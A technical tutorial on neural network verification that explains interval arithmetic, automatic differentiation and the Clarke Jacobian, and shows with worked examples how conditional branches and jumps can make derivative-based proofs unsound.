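# Conditional branches and nondifferentiable operations in neural network verification

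## Computation graphs, verification and the use of derivatives

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained neural network has a stated property for every input in a region. For example, the property might be that an image classifier keeps its answer when each pixel changes by a small amount, or that a controller brings a machine back to rest from any starting position in some range. Testing cannot prove such a property because the region contains infinitely many inputs, and the property may fail only on a patch too small for any test to hit. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026) describe the same problem for networks that solve differential equations in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*. Without strong extra assumptions, values at finitely many points give no tight guaranteed error bound. Verifiers therefore analyze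 the formula that the network computes.

Many verification methods also use the derivatives of the formula a network computes, because a bound on the derivative limits how much the output can change between two inputs. If-then-else constructs and operations with sharp corners complicate this, to a degree that depends on what the derivative is used for.

### The function as a graph

A computation graph is a directed acyclic graph, that is, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Its nodes are elementary operations, such as an addition or a multiplication, and its edges carry their results. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on one of the leading verifiers, use this small example:

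f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3

ReLU, the most common nonlinear operation in neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The graph has four operations, in order: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply ReLU, and add 3. For x = 2, they produce 4, 3, 3 and 6. For x = 0, they produce 0, −1, 0 and 3.

Real networks have millions of such nodes, but the format is the same. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) uses this kind of graph to represent any program that stops after finitely many steps and always gives the same result for the same input. An if-then-else becomes a conditional branch, an operation that returns the result of one of two sub-computations (its arms) depending on a test (its guard).

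The verification problem is then to prove that

F(x) > 0 for every x in a box B,

where a box is a product of intervals, one for each input. F is usually an expression built around the network. For a classifier it can be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. For a controller, F can contain the controller, the physics of the machine and a third function that measures distance from the goal, all in one graph.

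A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always decides the property, given enough time. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, so soundness alone does not make a verifier useful. In the workflow that Li and colleagues describe, the verifier first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with one quick pass of bounds. If neither settles the question, it cuts the box into smaller boxes and bounds F on each. If time runs out, it returns "unknown".

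These bounds are enclosures, which are computed sets that provably contain every value, or every derivative, that occurs on a region. If an enclosure of F on B contains only positive numbers, the property holds. If it also contains negative numbers, the result is inconclusive, because the enclosure may be too wide. A bound therefore needs to be both sound and tight enough to be useful.

### Interval arithmetic

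The simplest way to get an enclosure is to run the graph on intervals in place of numbers. Gründler and colleagues give the standard rules in terms of endpoints:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd

In the example, x can be anywhere in [0, 1]. Doubling gives [0, 2], and subtracting 1 gives [−1, 1]. ReLU never decreases, so we need only apply it to the two endpoints, which gives [0, 1]. Adding 3 gives [3, 4]. These four steps prove that f(x) > 2.5 for all of the infinitely many inputs. The enclosure is exact here, since f(0) = 3 and f(1) = 4.

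The intervals are sound because each node's interval contains everything the node can output, given its incoming intervals, and this carries over from node to node. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in their paper on *immrax*, a software toolbox for such computations, state as a proposition that a composition of enclosures is an enclosure of the composition. The operations don't have to be smooth or even continuous, as long as each has a sound rule for computing its interval.

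The bounds from interval arithmetic can be much wider than the true range. For F(x) = x − x² on [0.4, 0.6], the true range is [0.24, 0.25], but interval arithmetic gives [0.4, 0.6] − [0.16, 0.36] = [0.04, 0.44], which is forty times as wide. The subtraction rule treats x and x² as if they could vary independently, so it combines the smallest x with the largest x², even though no single input produces both.

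All of this applies to exact real arithmetic, but computers round their results. Harapanahalli and colleagues note that their toolbox does not bound rounding errors. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) present *TORCHLEAN*, a framework for neural networks inside the proof assistant Lean. They list rounding as one reason a proof about a model may not hold for the program that actually runs. To address this, they keep a single graph and interpret it over real numbers, floating-point numbers or intervals as needed.

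### Automatic differentiation

Derivatives can be computed by reinterpreting the graph in a similar way. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to the elementary operations one by one, using numerical values instead of deriving a formula for the derivative of the whole function. The result is exact apart from rounding error. Automatic differentiation has two modes.

Forward mode carries a derivative along with each value. A neat way to do so uses dual numbers, which have the form a + bε, where ε is a symbol with ε² = 0 but ε ≠ 0. The first part is the value and the second part is the derivative. Multiplication then reproduces the product rule:

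(a + bε)(c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε

An elementary function g turns a + bε into g(a) + g′(a)bε, which is the chain rule. To differentiate the example at x = 2, we start with 2 + ε. The four operations give 4 + 2ε, 3 + 2ε, 3 + 2ε and 6 + 2ε, so f(2) = 6 and f′(2) = 2. At x = 0, the ReLU receives −1 + 2ε. Its value and slope at −1 are both 0, so it outputs 0, which gives f(0) = 3 and f′(0) = 0.

Reverse mode first runs the graph forward and stores the intermediate values. It then works backward from the output, computing the output's derivative with respect to each node. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) uses the example y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at (2, 5). The derivative with respect to x₁ is 5.5, the sum of 1/2 from the logarithm and 5 from the product. The derivative with respect to x₂ is about 1.72, the sum of 2 from the product and −cos 5 ≈ −0.28 from the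 sine term. One backward pass computes both derivatives, whereas forward mode needs one pass per input.

For a verification problem with many inputs and one output F, reverse mode takes much less computation than forward mode, but its memory use grows with the length of the computation. Forward mode is still useful on small devices. In *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation*, Kamaldar (2026) compiles networks into dual-number code for microcontrollers. Apart from scalar variables, one pass writes to memory that holds at most four numbers per neuron of the widest layer, regardless of the network's depth. Even so, reverse-mode code ran faster in three experiments.

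Both modes differentiate the operations that the program executed for one particular input. If the program contains a conditional branch, the chain rule runs through the arm taken, and the branch condition contributes nothing to the derivative. Many systems first record a trace of the execution. As *A Simple Differentiable Programming Language* (2019) describes, tracing typically removes the control structures before differentiation starts. Ignoring the branch condition is harmless for most single inputs, but it can make a proof about a region of inputs badly wrong.

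A proof needs an enclosure of the derivative over the whole box. Harapanahalli and colleagues obtain one by running the differentiated computation in interval arithmetic. Li and colleagues instead add nodes to the graph that compute the gradient, then bound the enlarged graph like any other, using linear functions instead of intervals. The method extends to second derivatives. *Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems* (2026) propagates enclosures of the value and the first and second derivatives layer by layer through a network whose activation function, tanh, is smooth everywhere.

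### What verifiers do with derivatives

The most direct use is a better enclosure of F itself. Let X be a box, c a point in it and J(X) an enclosure of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, over X. Then

F(X) ⊆ F(c) + J(X)(X − c).

This is the mean value enclosure, which follows from the mean value theorem on the straight line from c to any other point of X. For x − x² on [0.4, 0.6], the derivative 1 − 2x lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. With c = 0.5, the enclosure is 0.25 + [−0.2, 0.2] · [−0.1, 0.1] = [0.23, 0.27], a tenth as wide as the result from interval arithmetic. Shrinking the box by a factor of ten, to [0.49, 0.51], makes the interval arithmetic result ten times narrower, with a width of 0.04, and the mean value enclosure a hundred times narrower, with a width of 0.0004.

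The mean value enclosure is not always tighter than plain interval arithmetic. Harapanahalli and colleagues give the example of (x₁ + x₂)² with both inputs in [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 0.04], while the mean value enclosure gives [−0.08, 0.08]. Their proposition on the mean value enclosure assumes that the function F is differentiable and that J(X) contains the Jacobian of F at every point of X.

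A Lipschitz certificate needs only one number, the local Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points of a region. Within distance R of a point s, the output can differ from F(s) by at most L · R, so F stays positive if F(s) > L · R. In the example, L is 0.2 and R is 0.1, which again gives F ≥ 0.23. *RecurJac* (2018) tightens the bound by integrating the Lipschitz constants of all the smaller balls around s. The constant for radius t is 2t in the example, so the integral up to 0.1 is 0.01 and the bound becomes F ≥ 0.24, which is exact. The certificate requires L to be finite, which rules out discontinuities but permits sharp corners. Computing L from derivatives takes some care when the function has such corners.

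The signs of the partial derivatives can also be enough for a proof. If a partial derivative is nonnegative throughout the box, F never decreases as that input increases, so its minimum lies at the lower end of that input's range. If no partial derivative changes sign in the box, evaluating F at one corner completes the proof. This inference from derivatives assumes that F is continuous, since a sudden drop may not show up in any derivative. Monotonicity itself does not require continuity, and some methods obtain it by construction. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) writes a network as a difference Φ₊ − Φ₋ of two non-decreasing functions. On a box with lowest corner l and highest corner u, the output then lies between Φ₊(l) − Φ₋(u) and Φ₊(u) − Φ₋(l), and computing these bounds requires no derivatives.

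In these three cases the derivative is a means to an end. In control theory it is often part of the property. To show that a system ẋ = f(x) returns to an equilibrium, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and prove that it keeps falling:

∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ −κV(x) for some κ > 0.

For f(x) = −x and V(x) = x² on [1, 2], the gradient 2x lies in [2, 4] and f lies in [−2, −1], so their product lies in [−8, −2] and V decreases over time. Since V lies in [1, 4], these intervals prove the condition ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ −κV(x) for κ = 1/2. The condition actually holds for κ = 2, so the bound is sound but understates the decay rate by a factor of four. A barrier condition also bounds the product of a gradient with f. It uses a function h that is nonnegative exactly on the safe states and requires ∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −αh(x) for some α >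 0, which keeps the system in those states.

Li and colleagues require V to be differentiable and h to be continuously differentiable. ReLU networks generally meet neither requirement, so a verifier that assigns a value to the gradient where none exists is checking a different statement from the original. For discrete-time systems, one can avoid this problem by comparing V before and after a step, which requires no gradient.

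### Kinks and jumps

A kink is a point where a function is continuous but has no single derivative. ReLU has one at 0, where the slope changes from 0 to 1. The example f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 inherits it at x = 1/2, with slope 0 on the left and 2 on the right. A jump is a point where the output itself is discontinuous. Two one-line functions are enough to show the difference:

- ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
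- (x > 0 ? 1 : 0), programmers' notation for "1 if x > 0, otherwise 0"

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, because the second term is zero for positive x and the first is zero for negative x. Its derivative is 1 everywhere, including at 0, so the function meets every assumption above. Its computation graph does not, because both ReLU nodes have a kink at x = 0 and so have no derivative there for the chain rule to use. The proof by George and colleagues that reverse mode computes the correct derivative requires a correct local derivative at each node, so it does not apply at x = 0.

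This hardly matters for a single input, because Kamaldar only has to assume that the state does not put any ReLU exactly at 0, and almost no state does. But a box can easily contain a whole surface of kinks. The mean value enclosure may still work there, although the theorem as stated does not apply. For f on [0, 1] with c = 1/2, taking J = [0, 2] from the slopes 0 and 2 gives 3 + [0, 2] · [−0.5, 0.5] = [2, 4], which contains the true range [3, 4]. The Clarke Jacobian, a generalised derivative, justifies this use of the enclosure.

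The step function (x > 0 ? 1 : 0) has derivative 0 everywhere except at x = 0, where its output jumps from 0 to 1. Between −δ and δ, the ratio of output change to input change is 1/(2δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks, so the function has no finite Lipschitz constant on any box around 0. Interval arithmetic can still bound the output. If the interval for x allows both outcomes of the guard, the sound bound is the smallest interval that contains the results of both arms, here [0, 1].

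ReLU is a conditional branch, (x > 0 ? x : 0), with the same guard as the step function. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the chosen arm changes, which for both functions is the point x = 0. ReLU's arms, x and 0, are equal there, so its output is continuous and only the slope changes, while the step function's output jumps because its arms are 1 and 0.

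## Why differentiating the executed path can give a false proof

For the step function (x > 0 ? 1 : 0), automatic differentiation returns 0 at every input, even at the jump. A verifier that relies on these derivatives can "prove" that the function is constant, because the jump doesn't show up in any of them.

### What happens to the guard

Blondel and Roulet write a conditional branch as a formula. Let π be 1 if the guard holds and 0 if it doesn't, and let v₁ and v₀ be the results of the two arms. The output is then

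π · v₁ + (1 − π) · v₀.

If all three depend on x, the product rule gives the derivative

π′ · (v₁ − v₀) + π · v₁′ + (1 − π) · v₀′.

π is constant except where it switches between 0 and 1, so π′ is 0 wherever it exists. The first term disappears, leaving only the derivative of the executed arm. But only the first term contains v₁ − v₀, the height of the jump at the decision boundary.

Software that traces only the executed arm never computes the first term. TensorFlow, for example, evaluates the condition before it differentiates, according to *Denotationally Correct, Purely Functional, Efficient Reverse-mode Automatic Differentiation* (2022).

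The same thing happens with dual numbers. To differentiate (x > 0 ? x² : 3x) at x = 2, we start with 2 + ε. The guard compares 2 with 0 and ignores the ε part. It holds, so the program squares the input and gets 4 + 4ε. At x = −1 the guard fails, so the program multiplies the input by 3 and gets −3 + 3ε. The ε coefficients, 4 and 3, are the correct derivatives.

Differentiating the executed path gives the correct derivative when the guard has the same outcome at all nearby inputs. *A Simple Differentiable Programming Language* proves this. If the guard holds throughout a neighborhood of x, the conditional branch and its first arm are the same function there, so they have the same derivative. The paper's language requires a guard that holds or fails at a point to do the same at all nearby points, so that this argument applies wherever a program is defined. A guard like x > 0 must therefore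 be undefined at x = 0, which makes the conditional branch undefined there too, whereas ordinary programs return a value at x = 0.

### A false certificate for the step function

Suppose we want to prove that the step function stays below 0.5 on [−1, 1]. In the form used above, the property is

F(x) = 0.5 − (x > 0 ? 1 : 0) > 0.

This is false for every positive x. But both arms have derivative 0, so a verifier that collects the derivatives of both arms gets J = {0}. The mean value enclosure of the step function around c = −0.5 is then

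0 + {0} · [−0.5, 1.5] = {0},

while the function actually takes the values 0 and 1. The Lipschitz certificate fails in the same way. If the verifier takes the largest derivative as the Lipschitz constant, it gets L = 0. The farthest point of the box is at distance R = 1.5, and F(−0.5) = 0.5 is greater than L · R = 0, so the verifier declares the false property proved.

The error comes from the step that turns derivatives into a statement about outputs. If a function has finitely many kinks and no jumps, its change between two points is the integral of its derivative. With jumps, the change is

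F(b) − F(a) = (integral of F′ from a to b) + (sum of the jumps between a and b).

For the step function between −0.5 and 1, the integral is 0 and the jump is 1. The certificate includes only the integral.

Using a smaller box doesn't remove the error. On [−0.001, 0.001], the enclosure around −0.0005 is still {0}, although the output reaches 1. The excess width of interval arithmetic, by contrast, shrinks with the box and never makes a bound unsound.

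The same thing happens with sloped arms, where the derivative might look less suspicious than 0 everywhere. The function (x > 0 ? x − 5 : x) has slope 1 in both arms. On [−1, 1], its mean value enclosure around −0.5 is −0.5 + 1 · [−0.5, 1.5] = [−1, 1]. The monotonicity test gives the same lower bound, because it uses the positive derivative to place the minimum at the left end, where the output is −1. But at x = 0.1 the output is −4.9, which is below that bound.

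Plain interval arithmetic avoids this error as long as the graph contains both arms. A trace of the run at x = −0.5 contains only the constant 0, so a network exported from that trace is missing the other arm, and any verification method applied to it will bound the wrong function.

### Wrong values at kinks

Even when a function has no jumps, automatic differentiation can return a wrong number at a kink. TensorFlow and PyTorch both use 0 as the derivative of ReLU at 0. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the chain rule at x = 0 then gives

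ReLU′(0) · 1 − ReLU′(0) · (−1) = 2 · ReLU′(0) = 0,

although the function equals x and its derivative is 1. The example comes from Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*. They also write x as 10x − 9(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), for which both libraries return 10.

No single value of ReLU′(0) works for every program. Setting it to 1/2 would fix both cases, but x also equals ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x). If s is the value chosen for ReLU′(0), the chain rule gives a derivative of s² + s at x = 0 for this version. That equals the correct value, 1, only if s = (−1 ± √5)/2, which is about 0.618 or −1.618.

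The result can also be wrong when the whole function has a kink. ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x) has slope 1/2 to the left of 0 and slope 1 to the right. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) point out in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* that automatic differentiation returns a slope of 0 at x = 0, which is not between the two slopes.

These errors depend on the program's code as well as the function it computes. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) reports an experiment with two ReLU programs that both compute the maximum of four numbers. The difference between their outputs is always 0, but PyTorch returned a nonzero derivative of that difference for some inputs.

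### Guards that test for equality

A conditional branch can cause the same kind of error even when the function has no kink. Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls*, give the example of a function that returns 0 if x == 0 and x otherwise. This function equals x everywhere, but at x = 0 the program executes the branch that returns the constant 0, so automatic differentiation gives a derivative of 0 instead of 1.

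If the special arm returns sin(x) instead, the output is the same and the derivative is cos(0) = 1, which is correct. But if a compiler substitutes x = 0 into the arm before differentiation, sin(x) becomes the constant 0 and the derivative is incorrectly 0 again.

A branch arm that runs for only one input can matter, because programmers add such arms as shortcuts for common inputs. For example, linear algebra libraries often have a fast path for multiplication by 0 or 1. Computers can also represent only finitely many numbers, so the chance of hitting a particular one isn't zero.

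Beck and Fischer called this the "if-problem" in 1994. Masse, Masse and Ollivier (2017), in *Automatic differentiation of hybrid models Illustrated by Diffedge Graphic Methodology*, illustrate it with

F(x) = (1 − cos x)/x for x ≠ 0, and F(0) = 0.

The special case is necessary here because the formula would divide by zero at x = 0. For small x, 1 − cos x is close to x²/2, so F(x) is close to x/2. The derivative at 0 is therefore 1/2, but most implementations return 0.

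One of their repairs replaces the constant 0 with the start of the Taylor series, x/2 − x³/24 + …, which has the right value and slope at 0. They also suggest using this polynomial whenever |x| ≤ 0.1, because it is more accurate than the original formula for small x. As they note, this makes the function discontinuous at 0.1. Their polynomial differs from the original formula there by about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, far less than ordinary rounding error, but a proof in exact arithmetic has to allow for the jump.

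### Correct almost everywhere

Automatic differentiation does not always compute the derivative. In *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) describe what it does compute for a large class of functions, which they call piecewise analytic under analytic partition (PAP). The input space of a PAP function can be divided into finitely or countably many pieces, each described by inequalities between analytic functions, which are functions that equal their Taylor series near every point. On each piece, the PAP function agrees with an analytic function defined on an open set containing that piece.

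An intensional derivative consists of the derivatives of these analytic functions, each used on its own piece. For ReLU, the pieces can be x > 0, with the function x, and x ≤ 0, with the function 0. This gives the derivative 0 at x = 0, as in TensorFlow and PyTorch. But {0} can also be a piece of its own, with the function c · x. This function equals ReLU at 0 for any c, so any number c is a possible intensional derivative there. The equality guard above also makes {0} a separate piece, for the function x, with c = 0.

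Any program built from constants, inputs, PAP operations and if-then-else expressions with guards of the form e > 0 computes a PAP function. Automatic differentiation returns an intensional derivative of that function if it uses an intensional derivative for each elementary operation. Every intensional derivative equals the ordinary derivative almost everywhere, meaning that the exceptions have zero total length, area or volume.

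The proof needs more than each operation having few kinks, because one operation can send every input to a kink of the next. For example, let f(x) = 1/2 for all x, and let g(y) = ReLU(y − 1/2) + 1/2. The only kink of g is at y = 1/2, where f sends every input, so the ordinary chain rule for g(f(x)) never applies. Intensional derivatives avoid the problem because they satisfy the chain rule at every input.

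The step function is also PAP, and 0 is its correct derivative almost everywhere, so the false certificate used derivatives that satisfy the theorem. The certificate is wrong on half of the box, even though the step function is nondifferentiable at only one point of [−1, 1].

### Why this can be enough for training

Gradient descent uses derivatives to choose its next step, and a wrong derivative at one point often affects only that step. But it can also stop the descent entirely. Lee, Yu and colleagues consider a program that computes x² but has a separate branch that returns the constant 1 when x = 1. Differentiating that branch gives 0, so gradient descent that starts at x = 1 never moves. They conjecture that for functions with finite local Lipschitz constants, random starting points avoid this problem with probability 1.

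*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes a positive result by Bolte and Pauwels, who introduced conservative fields, which are set-valued derivatives that are consistent with the function along almost all curves. Automatic differentiation of nonsmooth programs produces such a field, and this is enough to prove that stochastic gradient descent converges with probability 1. The theory covers only functions that are locally Lipschitz and meet some further conditions, so it excludes the step function.

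The theorem's "almost everywhere" guarantee allows an error at every floating-point number, because there are finitely many of them and a finite set has zero total length. Lee, Park and Aiken construct a program with such errors by adding a term like ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(c − x) for every floating-point number c. The program computes x plus a constant, but its computed derivative is wrong at every floating-point number.

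They also show that ordinary networks behave much better. If every neuron has its own bias, an adjustable constant added to its input, automatic differentiation with respect to the parameters is correct wherever the network is differentiable in those parameters. But verifiers usually need derivatives with respect to the input. Consider

ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(−x + b₂)

at x = 0 with both biases equal to 0. As a function of the biases, it has a real kink, because b₁ and b₂ can change independently, so there is no derivative to get wrong. As a function of x, it is smooth with derivative 1, and automatic differentiation returns 0. The guarantee for training therefore doesn't carry over to verification, even for the same network.

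A proof about a region also has to hold at every input in it, however unlikely, because a single counterexample makes the claim false. Randomness can keep training away from a bad point, but a proof still has to cover that point.

### What a set of derivatives can repair

There are three different failures here:

- **A wrong value at a point.** The derivative of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at 0 comes out as 0 instead of 1.
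- **A point derivative used for a region.** The function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 really does have derivative 0 at x = 0. Using that 0 for all of [0, 1] gives the enclosure {3}, although the output at x = 1 is 4.
- **A missing jump.** The derivatives of the step function are correct on both sides of 0, but they leave out the change in between.

A set-valued derivative can repair a wrong value at a point, since the set only has to contain the correct value. Hückelheim, Larson and Menickelly (2026), in *Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation*, compute such a set by running the program once for each combination of alternatives at its kinks and differentiating every run. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at 0, this gives the slopes 0, 1 and 2. They prove that, for a continuous function, the convex hull of the slopes contains the Clarke generalised derivative if the runs cover every alternative that occurs arbitrarily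 close to the point. The number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of kinks, and the set can be too wide. In this example the correct slope is 1, but the set also contains 0 and 2 because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent, although both depend on x. Their software is designed for optimization, where a set at one point is useful, but a verifier needs a set for the whole box.

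The set of derivatives for a box must include those from every arm that some input in the box can reach. Vavasis (2018), in *Some notes on applying computational divided differencing in optimization*, meets the same issue when computing the difference f(x + s) − f(x) accurately. One can usually differentiate inside each arm of an if-then-else, but the two points in a difference may use different arms. For splines, which are polynomials joined end to end, Vavasis splits the difference at the joins and adds up the parts, which works because the polynomials agree there. If they didn't, the sum would also need the height of each jump.

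The derivatives of the arms don't determine the height of the jump. For the step function, collecting the derivatives of both arms over the whole box still gives {0}. Replacing the guard with a steep smooth function would produce a large derivative near 0, but the verifier would then be proving something about a different function. The arm derivatives omit the term π′ · (v₁ − v₀), which can be ignored safely only if the arms agree at the decision boundary. Before using derivatives across a guard, a verifier must therefore prove that the arms agree there or bound the jump separately.

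## The Clarke Jacobian and its rule for branches

The Clarke Jacobian is a set-valued derivative that gives sound bounds on the output of functions that have kinks but no jumps. It applies to ReLU, max, clipping and many conditional branches whose arms agree at the decision boundary. Its rules resemble those of ordinary calculus, but most of them give a set that contains the true Clarke Jacobian and may be larger.

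### Definition

A function is locally Lipschitz if every point has a neighborhood on which the function has a finite Lipschitz constant. By Rademacher's theorem, such a function is differentiable almost everywhere, so even a kink has differentiable points arbitrarily close to it. The Clarke Jacobian ∂f(x) collects the limits of the ordinary Jacobians J at such points as they approach x:

∂f(x) = co { lim J(xⱼ) : xⱼ → x, with f differentiable at every xⱼ }.

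Here co stands for the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages. Three examples:

- For ReLU at 0, points on the left have slope 0 and points on the right have slope 1. The limits are 0 and 1, and their convex hull is [0, 1].
- For |x| at 0, the limits are −1 and 1, so the Clarke Jacobian is [−1, 1].
- For max(x₁, x₂) at a point where x₁ = x₂, the function equals x₁ on one side, with gradient (1, 0), and x₂ on the other, with gradient (0, 1). The hull consists of all vectors (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1.

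Clarke (1976), in *On the Inverse Function Theorem*, showed that a function with kinks has a Lipschitz inverse near a point if every matrix in its Clarke Jacobian at that point is invertible. In one dimension, this means that the set doesn't contain 0. For 2x + |x| at 0, the set is [1, 3], so the function has an inverse there. For |x| at 0, the set contains 0, and the function has no inverse near that point.

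If f has a continuous derivative near x, all the limits agree and ∂f(x) contains only J(x). Having a derivative at x is not enough. The function x² sin(1/x), with value 0 at x = 0, has derivative 0 there. But its slope at other points is 2x sin(1/x) − cos(1/x), which oscillates between about −1 and 1 as x approaches 0, so the Clarke Jacobian at 0 is [−1, 1]. The extra slopes don't loosen a verifier's bound for any region around 0, because that bound has to include them anyway.

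### From derivatives to outputs

In ordinary calculus, the mean value theorem states that the average slope between two points equals the slope at some point in between. Kinks break this. Between −1 and 2, the function |x| rises by 1 over a distance of 3, so its average slope is 1/3, but its only slopes are −1 and 1. Clarke's mean value theorem repairs this with a convex hull:

f(y) − f(x) ∈ co ∂f([x, y]) (y − x),

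where [x, y] is the line segment from x to y and ∂f([x, y]) is the union of the Clarke Jacobians along it. In the example, 1/3 is the weighted average of slope −1 over a third of the segment and slope 1 over the other two thirds.

Functions with several outputs need the hull even if they are smooth. For example, the point (cos t, sin t) goes once around a circle as t goes from 0 to 2π. Its total change is zero, so its average velocity is zero, even though it moves at speed 1 the whole time.

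A Lipschitz bound follows in a few steps. Let X be a convex region, and suppose that every matrix in ∂f(X) has norm at most K, meaning that it stretches no vector by more than a factor of K. By the triangle inequality, a weighted average of such matrices also has norm at most K. For any x and y in X, the whole segment between them lies in X, so the theorem gives f(y) − f(x) = M(y − x) for some M with norm at most K. Therefore

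‖f(y) − f(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖y − x‖,

and K is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves that the smallest such K equals the Lipschitz constant of f on an open convex region. The constant can't be smaller because, at any point where f is differentiable, we can take a tiny step in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most. As the step shrinks, the ratio of output change to input change approaches the norm of that Jacobian.

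Jordan and Dimakis prove the upper bound by integrating the slope of f along the segment from x to y. The entire segment can lie on a kink, as it does for max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Along the segment, f is still a Lipschitz function of one variable, so it has a slope at almost every point. They prove that this slope can't exceed the bound given by the Jacobians at nearby differentiable points. In the max example, every element (t, 1 − t) of the Clarke Jacobian gives the correct change, t + (1 − t) = 1.

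They state their theorem for any open set, but the proof needs the segment to stay inside the set. For example, the function that clips x to [0, 1] has slope 0 everywhere on the open set made up of (−2, −1) and (1, 2), yet its value is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. A verifier that works on a single box doesn't have this problem, because boxes are convex.

The same argument justifies the mean value enclosure for functions with kinks. If J(X) is a matrix of intervals that contains ∂F(x) for every x in the box X, it also contains the convex hull of all these sets, because a matrix of intervals is a convex set. The enclosure F(c) + J(X)(X − c) is therefore sound for any c in X, and so the result [2, 4] for ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 on [0, 1] is sound.

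### Why we can leave out some points

The definition of ∂f(x) skips all points where f has no derivative. Clarke showed that we can also skip any other set of measure zero (zero length, area or volume) without changing the result.

The one-dimensional case shows why this is safe for Lipschitz functions. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L, and we cover the omitted points with intervals of total length δ. Then f can change by at most L · δ in total on those intervals. We can make δ as small as we like, so the omitted points contribute nothing to the change in f.

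*LipBaB* (2021), a method for computing Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks, uses a related shortcut to find the largest norm in the Clarke Jacobian. A norm is convex, so its maximum over a convex hull occurs at an extreme point. The extreme points of the Clarke Jacobian are limits of ordinary Jacobians, so the method can ignore kinks.

The first step of the argument requires a finite L, which doesn't exist near a jump. For example, the step function (x > 0 ? 1 : 0) isn't locally Lipschitz at 0, so it has no Clarke Jacobian there, and none of the theorems above apply to it.

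Continuity alone doesn't help either. The standard example is the Cantor function, versions of which Lee and colleagues use to refute plausible arguments about automatic differentiation. It rises continuously from 0 to 1 on [0, 1]. It equals 1/2 on the middle third, 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on forever. The flat pieces have total length 1, so the derivative is 0 almost everywhere despite the rise. After k steps, each remaining piece has length 1/3ᵏ and the function rises by 1/2ᵏ on it. Its average slope there is (3/2)ᵏ, which grows without limit, so the function has no finite Lipschitz constant.

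### Sum, product and chain rules

To find the Clarke Jacobian of a whole computation graph, we need rules for combining operations. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, build a small programming language on such rules, most of which come from Clarke's work. For locally Lipschitz functions f₁ and f₂ with a single output,

- ∂(f₁ + f₂)(x) ⊆ ∂f₁(x) + ∂f₂(x)
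- ∂(f₁ · f₂)(x) ⊆ f₁(x) · ∂f₂(x) + f₂(x) · ∂f₁(x)

where the sum of two sets contains every sum of an element of one and an element of the other. If h is a function of one variable with a continuous derivative, such as exp or tanh, the chain rule is exact:

∂(h(f))(x) = h′(f(x)) · ∂f(x).

If h also has kinks, the chain rule becomes an inclusion whose right side is the convex hull of all products of an element of ∂h(f(x)) and an element of ∂f(x). For a ReLU network, these products alternate between weight matrices and diagonal matrices of ReLU slopes, where the slope can be any value in [0, 1] for a neuron whose input is exactly 0. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) and *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) both derive upper bounds on the Lipschitz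 constant from this formula.

The definition explains why the sum rule is an inclusion. An element of ∂(f₁ + f₂)(x) comes from a sequence of points that approaches x, and the same sequence applies to both functions. In ∂f₁(x) + ∂f₂(x), the two terms can come from different sequences, so this set contains every element of ∂(f₁ + f₂)(x) and can also contain others.

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, shows how much this can matter. Coming from the right, the two terms have slopes 1 and 0. Coming from the left, they have slopes 0 and 1. The sum is 1 either way, so the Clarke Jacobian at 0 is {1}. But each term by itself has the Clarke Jacobian [0, 1], so the sum rule gives

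[0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2].

The endpoint 2 combines the first term's slope to the right of 0 with the second term's slope to the left of 0.

The result [0, 2] is sound because it contains the true slope, 1. On the box [−δ, δ], the mean value enclosure around 0 is [0, 2] · [−δ, δ] = [−2δ, 2δ], twice as wide as the true range. Shrinking the box doesn't improve this ratio while it contains 0, but splitting the box at 0 does, because the slope is exactly 1 inside each half.

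The product rule can lose just as much precision. The function (1 + |x|)(1 − |x|) equals 1 − x², which has derivative 0 at x = 0. Both factors have the value 1 and the Clarke Jacobian [−1, 1] there, so the rule gives [−2, 2].

Jordan and Dimakis prove that the chain rule gives exactly the Clarke Jacobian of a ReLU network for almost all choices of weights and biases, so this kind of slack is rare in that sense. But programs written by hand often use the same variable twice, as these examples do.

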